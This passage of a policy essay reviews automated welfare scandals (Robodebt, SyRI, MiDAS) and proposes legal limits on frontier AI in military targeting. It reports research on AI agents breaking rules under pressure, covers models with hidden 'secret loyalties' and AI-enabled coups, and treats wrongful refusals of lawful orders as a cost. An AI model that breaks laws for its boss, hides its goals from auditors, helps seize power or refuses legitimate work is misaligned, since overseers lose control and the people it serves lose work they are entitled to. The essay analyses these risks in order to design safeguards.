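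Heavy public criticism of Robodebt began by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Tribunals rejected income averaging in many cases, but the scheme continued, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts. Each decision settled only one person's debt, so the government could lose a case and still use the method on everyone else. That changed in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid.

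By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had collected more than A$750 million of this. In a 2020 settlement, it agreed to repay more than A$720 million, drop demands for about A$400 million and pay A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

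A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and linked it to at least three suicides. It also heard that officials had ignored advice that the scheme might be illegal. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), victims used the new evidence to reopen the settlement, and a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people on June 23, 2026, almost 11 years after the scheme began. The additional money averages A$3,800 per person.

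Australia still has no general statute on automated government decisions, although the commission called for a consistent legal framework. The government was developing one in mid-2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill of her own in September. A narrower duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies begins on December 10, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More*. A newer tool sets funding levels for older people who need care, and human assessors cannot override it. The Senate has passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not passed it as of the iTnews report.

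M-25-21 might not have stopped a scheme like Australia's Robodebt in the United States, because the memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by humans. Robodebt used such a rule when it estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income by 26.

### SyRI and MiDAS

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined data such as work, tax, benefits and housing records to flag people for fraud investigations. Parliament authorized it in a statute that took effect in January 2014. The government did not tell people individually that the system had flagged them, and it kept the risk model secret so that fraudsters could not learn to avoid detection.

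Civil society groups sued in 2018. On February 5, 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that outsiders could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated, for example against residents of the poorer neighborhoods where the government had used it. The government did not appeal.

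A Dutch statute had permitted SyRI, but a treaty limited its use. Dutch law also lets organizations sue in the general interest, so nobody had to show that SyRI had flagged them personally. The ruling did not end the practice of combining government records. Ten months later, the lower house of parliament passed a broader data-sharing bill, which opponents called "Super SyRI".

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a person's earnings over weeks when the person had not worked. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many former claimants no longer checked, and could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. Penalties reached four times the disputed amount, and the state collected them from wages and tax refunds.

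The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in 2015, the year the first lawsuits began. An early review of 22,427 automated findings concluded that 93 percent were wrong. A fuller review put the error rate at 85 percent for 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44 percent for 22,589 in which staff had some role. The second rate may be lower because staff prevented many errors or because they handled easier cases. The experiments on automation bias suggest one possible reason why so many errors remained even when staff were involved.

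Michigan argued that the victims had sued too late and could not claim damages from the state. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state's supreme court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in July 2022. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, in addition to refunds it had already made.

| Case | Start | Practice stopped | Remedy | Time from start to remedy |
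|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | November 2019 | Final compensation approved, June 2026 | 10 years 11 months |
| SyRI | January 2014 | February 2020 | Court ruling, February 2020; no damages | 6 years 1 month |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | 2015 | Settlement, October 2022 | 9 years |

The table measures SyRI from the date its statute took effect, because the case did not depend on when the system first harmed a particular person. Some Australians and Michiganders got their money back sooner than the table shows. All three remedies came from general law on social security, privacy or due process, not from a statute on AI.

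### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties similar to those in M-25-21 into binding law. It classifies many public uses as high-risk, including deciding who qualifies for benefits, examining asylum and visa applications, and assessing the reliability of evidence for the police. Suppliers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most of these systems, and people can demand an explanation of many decisions that significantly affect them.

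In Europe, software that performs only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempted from the high-risk category, much as an American agency can declare a use not high-impact. But the European exemption never applies to software that profiles people. From 2019 until recently, ICE used a tool called Hurricane Score to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond. A European agency could not easily have exempted such a tool by saying that an officer made the final decision.

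Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as migration and essential services, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The same date applies to law enforcement and border management, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national oversight, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make many existing systems comply.

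Some EU bans have applied since February 2025, including one on predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. European lawmakers needed a new law to postpone the other rules, and they debated it publicly, whereas DHS revised Directive 139-08 without announcing it. In 2026, however, the postponed rules give a person refused asylum no more protection than a waived directive does.

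The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. According to its preamble, EU treaties leave national security to member states, and international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. If border police later use an army's image-recognition software to assess migrants, the act can apply to that use, but the army's use of the software to choose targets remains exempt.

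### Why lawsuits do less to limit lethal force

The Robodebt scheme sent its victims letters demanding money, and a person with old payslips could show that the figure was wrong. A person on a target list is not notified, and surviving relatives may never see the intelligence behind a strike. Relatives who sue usually lose, because American judges treat targeting as a political question or find that no statute allows damages. Robodebt and MiDAS also applied the same faulty methods to thousands of people, which made class actions practical, whereas each strike tends to involve different intelligence and a different commander.

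The prospect of an open trial can affect how officials use AI from the start. FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says* reports that Peter Hatch, an intelligence official in ICE's investigative arm, said defendants can obtain the AI inputs and outputs behind a criminal case, so his office asks whether it can audit a tool and trace its answers to source documents. Officers who approve air strikes do not expect defense lawyers to question how software ranked a target.

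Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and stop making arrests based solely on such matches. A court can enforce the agreement for four years, so the police department cannot waive the new rule on its own during that time. Federal border agents are much harder to sue. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let a man seek damages from a Border Patrol agent under the Constitution and left it to Congress to create such a remedy.

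Robodebt has cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion, which gives future ministers a reason to check whether an automated scheme is legal. Condolence payments put much less pressure on the Pentagon to change how it chooses targets, because it makes them voluntarily and decides how much to offer. It offered them to Zemari Ahmadi's family after the mistaken 2021 strike in Kabul.

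## Designing legal limits for frontier AI in government

People harmed by a strike can rarely sue, so limits on lethal uses of AI have to work mostly inside the government and before anyone fires. Frontier models make this harder because they can do many kinds of desk work and their suppliers may replace them within months, whereas a drone does a few things and changes little for years. Lawyers and AI researchers have proposed several kinds of limit with these differences in mind.

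### What frontier models change

A single model can do jobs that the law treats separately. The Senate committee's draft of the FY2027 defense act would set up a department-wide system for using AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The Pentagon is also testing AI for managing classified information, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. The same model could draft a budget memo and compare bombing plans. A rule that approved or banned the whole model would be too strict for the memo or too loose for the bombing plans.

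Approvals also go out of date quickly, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that the Pentagon's schedule for assessing models will not keep up.

AI agents can also replace people who might have refused an unlawful order. In 2004, officials who were ready to resign forced changes to the secret wiretapping program. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI agent, unlike an official, doesn't risk prison or a lawsuit by breaking the law. Unless someone designs the agent to obey the law, its main reason to do so is to keep its boss out of trouble. The paper calls such an agent an "AI henchman".

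In one hypothetical case, a prison warden punishes a prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but he might have nobody to sue if an AI agent ran the prison and did the same. The federal civil rights statute applies only to a "person", the medical staff acted on a forged note, and the state may be immune.

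Finally, it is hard to predict when a model will break a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for companies. Financial incentives, managers' demands and pressure from employees each caused large compliance failures. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of how they trained the models predicted which ones would do badly. Telling a model the penalty for a violation could backfire, because the model might then decide that the violation was worth the penalty.

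In *ScrapeBench* (2026), AI agents given neutral instructions obeyed websites' bans on automated copying less than 5 percent of the time. Ignoring a website's terms is far less serious than killing someone illegally, and models may well be more careful about killing. But these results are a good reason not to assume that a capable model will follow the law by default.

### Rules for decisions instead of weapons

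Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, so much of the military's AI falls outside it. Congress could instead regulate decisions, by covering any AI system that helps choose whom to kill, detain or watch. Civilian agencies already do something similar when they ask whether an AI output is a principal basis for a serious decision. Under such a law, the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons", which Tan criticizes, would matter less, because lawyers would ask what the software contributed to the decision, whether or not it was part of a weapon.

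Agencies would have to record when AI contributed to a decision, and inspectors general could check a sample. The obvious way around the rule is to claim that the AI was only one input among many. It is hard to prove that the AI was the "principal basis" for a decision if the officer also read two other reports. Congress could instead use the simpler test of whether the system proposed the person or place before any human did. Investigators could often establish that from timestamps.

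### Fresh review after a major change

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026 barred the military services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov. That rule is reasonable for a gun, but with a frontier model, nobody may know whether a change is material until they have tested it. A better rule for these models would require a quick set of standard tests after every change, and a full review if the results shifted.

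The department first has to notice that a model has changed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model, a short code calculated from the numbers that make up the model. If the fingerprint has changed, the model has changed. The proposal is meant to catch tampering, but it would also catch an ordinary update. NSPM-11 should also help, since, according to Nguyen, it demands that no company materially modify a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval.

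The fingerprint would not detect changes outside the model, but new instructions, a new data source or access to another tool could alter the recommendations just as much. The department might also write easy tests, so someone outside the program should approve them.

### Logs that inspectors general can read

A log is tamper-resistant if nobody can alter an old entry without leaving a trace. A common method is to include in each entry a code calculated from the previous entry, so that an altered entry no longer matches the code in the next one. Inspectors general would need their own automatically updated copy, because an agency that held the only copy could alter an entry and recalculate all the later codes.

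For a strike, the log should record the model's version, the request, the data the model used, its recommendation, the officer's decision and any steps the model skipped. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) notes that checks on an agent's final output miss failures to act, such as skipping a consent check. A targeting log could show that the model never opened the latest satellite image.

The Pentagon already requires its software developers to record which AI models and versions they used, and approved AI services must let designated authorities audit their use. Both requirements come from an instruction that took effect on September 8, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

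The main weakness of logs is that people usually read them after the AI has acted. Davidson and colleagues argue that delayed review helps mainly when a wrongdoer needs many bad responses from a model, and that in the military a single bad response could be catastrophic. The president can also fire inspectors general, so congressional staff from both parties who hold security clearances should have access to the logs too.

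### A duty to refuse unlawful instructions

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that government AI agents refuse illegal instructions, even from the officials they work for. Older proposals would have translated a few laws into computer code. Current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so developers could train them to follow a much broader set. The law would impose duties directly on the agents. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this the proposal's central innovation, because the agents would have legal duties without the full rights of legal persons.

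O'Keefe and colleagues propose requiring agencies to test an AI agent before giving it a sensitive job, and to deploy it only if it reaches a minimum score. They prefer this to relying on punishment afterward, because the government and its officials are often immune from lawsuits. They also suggest that Congress let people sue the federal government for harm done by an agent not designed to follow the law, and that courts set aside orders traceable to such an agent.

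An agent could pass the test and still break the law at work, for example when it is under pressure to perform. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 scenarios to test whether agents with strong performance incentives neglect legal, ethical or safety limits. In a military version, evaluators could tell the agent to find 1,000 targets in a day and check whether it still rejected the unlawful ones. A statute should require evidence of how the agent behaves under such conditions, because Okamoto and colleagues found that stating a rule in a model's instructions is not enough by itself.

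### Uses that could help a leader seize power

Davidson and colleagues argue that a very small group, or even one person, could take over a country using AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy. A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to him, or keep the most powerful models for himself. Someone at an AI company could also build a *secret loyalty* into a model, so that it passes its tests but later serves that person.

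They propose that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Each officer could command only a small group of autonomous weapons, or orders to a large group could require approval from several officials and possibly be subject to a court veto. They also recommend buying military AI from several suppliers and giving weapons an off-switch that does not depend on the model's judgment. More tentatively, they suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens.

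Congress could write the limit on command into law, and members from both parties could inspect the command arrangements. Auditors would need access to a model's training data to search for secret loyalties. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, a team that could only query a model failed to find its hidden objective, while teams with the training data succeeded.

Misuse of office software would be harder to catch. A president's staff might ask a model for a list of officials who had resisted an order, then for legal grounds to dismiss them, then for replacements. Each request could be lawful, and the pattern might be visible only across many sessions. Contract terms are also an unreliable safeguard, since the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's limits by turning to other suppliers.

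The paper acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but predicts that they would work better against opportunists, who would seize power only if it were easy. No coup of this kind has happened, so the argument rests on reasoning and the history of ordinary coups. Even so, a limit on how many weapons one person can direct seems worth adopting early, because armies already divide command among many officers.

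### Expiry dates and advance approval

Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed statute on autonomous weapons might at first expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to correct outdated rules. But if Congress deadlocked, the limit would disappear. Putting the expiry date on the permission would be safer. If Congress banned a use but allowed exceptions for two years at a time, a deadlock would leave the ban in place. The 2001 authorization for military force shows the danger of a permission with no expiry date.

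Under this design, a useful defensive system could also lose its legal basis during an unrelated budget dispute. Allowing a single 90-day extension, with notice to Congress, would reduce that risk.

Congress could require its own advance approval for a few uses, as Gillibrand's bill would for many autonomous weapons. These might include unsupervised weapons that attack people, armed autonomous systems inside the United States, and any system that lets one person direct a large robotic force. The list should stay short, because Congress would probably approve systems in bulk if it had to vote on dozens a year. Each approval should specify the permitted use and the tests the system must pass, rather than a particular model version, because an approval tied to one version would soon be obsolete.

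### A model clause for AI-recommended strikes

Several of these designs fit into one short clause:

A statute could bar agencies from striking a target that an AI system proposed unless the approving officer has confirmed the target from recent information that did not come through that system, a current approval covers the system for that kind of target, and the agency's inspector general automatically receives a tamper-resistant log of the recommendation and the decision. An approval would last one year, or end sooner if a change to the model, its instructions, tools or data altered more than 1 in 100 recommendations on tests that an independent evaluator had accepted. In an emergency, the head of the agency could suspend the approval requirement for one system for up to 14 days, once a year, and would have to notify the defense and intelligence committees within 48 hours. Agencies could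 not spend money on a strike that violates the statute, which would not apply to the interception of incoming weapons.

If a war started and a cyberattack disabled the approved model, the defense secretary could switch to an unreviewed one for 14 days, while officers continued to confirm and log each target. Two weeks is tight for a full review, but the department could have a backup model approved in peacetime. If the review failed, strikes could continue on targets that people had found. The word "recent" is a weak point in the clause. It should mean minutes for a mortar that is firing and perhaps 30 days for a building. If the agency could choose five years, the clause might not have protected the school in Minab.

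A secret CIA program would not be exempt. The White House chose who could review the wiretapping program. An automatic log would prevent that here, but officials could still run a separate copy of the model with logging switched off. Enforcing the clause would then depend on an engineer or budget official reporting them. Requiring two people to approve access to any unlogged copy would make such a copy harder to hide. The public would still learn nothing, so Congress should also require a yearly unclassified count of AI-recommended strikes and suspensions.

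Now suppose the supplier delivers a better model. The department runs both versions on 1,000 past cases with known answers.

| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | 958 | 22 |
| New model wrong | 12 | 8 |

Errors fall from 30 to 20, but the new model gets 12 cases wrong that the old one got right. Officers who had learned the old model's weaknesses would not expect those mistakes. At least 34 recommendations have changed, which is over the limit of 10, so the approval ends and the new model needs a full review. The department could keep using the old model during the review, but the old model makes more mistakes, so reviewers should give priority to updates that reduce errors.

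### Objections

The secrecy objection applies mainly to logs and outside testing. An archive of every proposed target would be valuable to an enemy, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. The inspector general could keep the archive on a classified network and give congressional staff access only in a secure room. The committees have handled drone strike video similarly. Outside testers could use invented cases, although these would reveal less about how the model performs in a real war.

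A stronger objection is that legal limits would slow the government's adoption of AI too much. O'Keefe and colleagues say this may be the most significant objection to their own proposal. They are optimistic about solving the problem but have not yet done so. Davidson and colleagues add that burdensome rules are easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. Some of Hegseth's methods for speeding up counter-drone approvals would help reduce delays, such as reusing another agency's test results and granting temporary approvals when tests find low risk.

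The hardest problem is deciding what is lawful. Suppose an official asks an AI agent to rank boats in the Caribbean for attack, relying on the administration's secret and disputed legal opinion. An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach eccentric conclusions. It could try to predict what a court would decide, but American judges have declined to rule on most of the drone cases. An agent that accepted the Justice Department's opinion would have gone along with the wiretapping in 2001. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a duty to refuse would intrude on the president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch.

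For now, a duty to refuse should probably cover only clear cases, such as killing prisoners, forging evidence or disabling the log. In a disputed case like the boat strikes, the agent could do the work but send the request to the inspector general. This would not satisfy anyone who thinks the strikes are murder, but it would give Congress a reason to write specific prohibitions, because an agent can apply those more reliably than a phrase like "appropriate judgment". Michael Horowitz, writing alongside Nguyen, warns of growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress sets, a problem that clearer wording would not solve.

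Agents may also refuse lawful orders, and even a low error rate could cause problems. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 instructions a day, of which one is unlawful. If it refuses that one but also refuses 1 in 1,000 of the lawful ones, about 10 of its 11 refusals will be mistakes. Staff would soon treat refusals as glitches. Tests therefore have to measure wrongful refusals as well as violations, as *ScrapeBench* does.

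A named official could be allowed to override a refusal in writing. The official would then be personally responsible for the order and could face prosecution if it was illegal. But an override takes time, and a missile interceptor may have only seconds, so the duty to refuse is better suited to systems that plan operations or recommend targets, where a person can still do the work if the software refuses.
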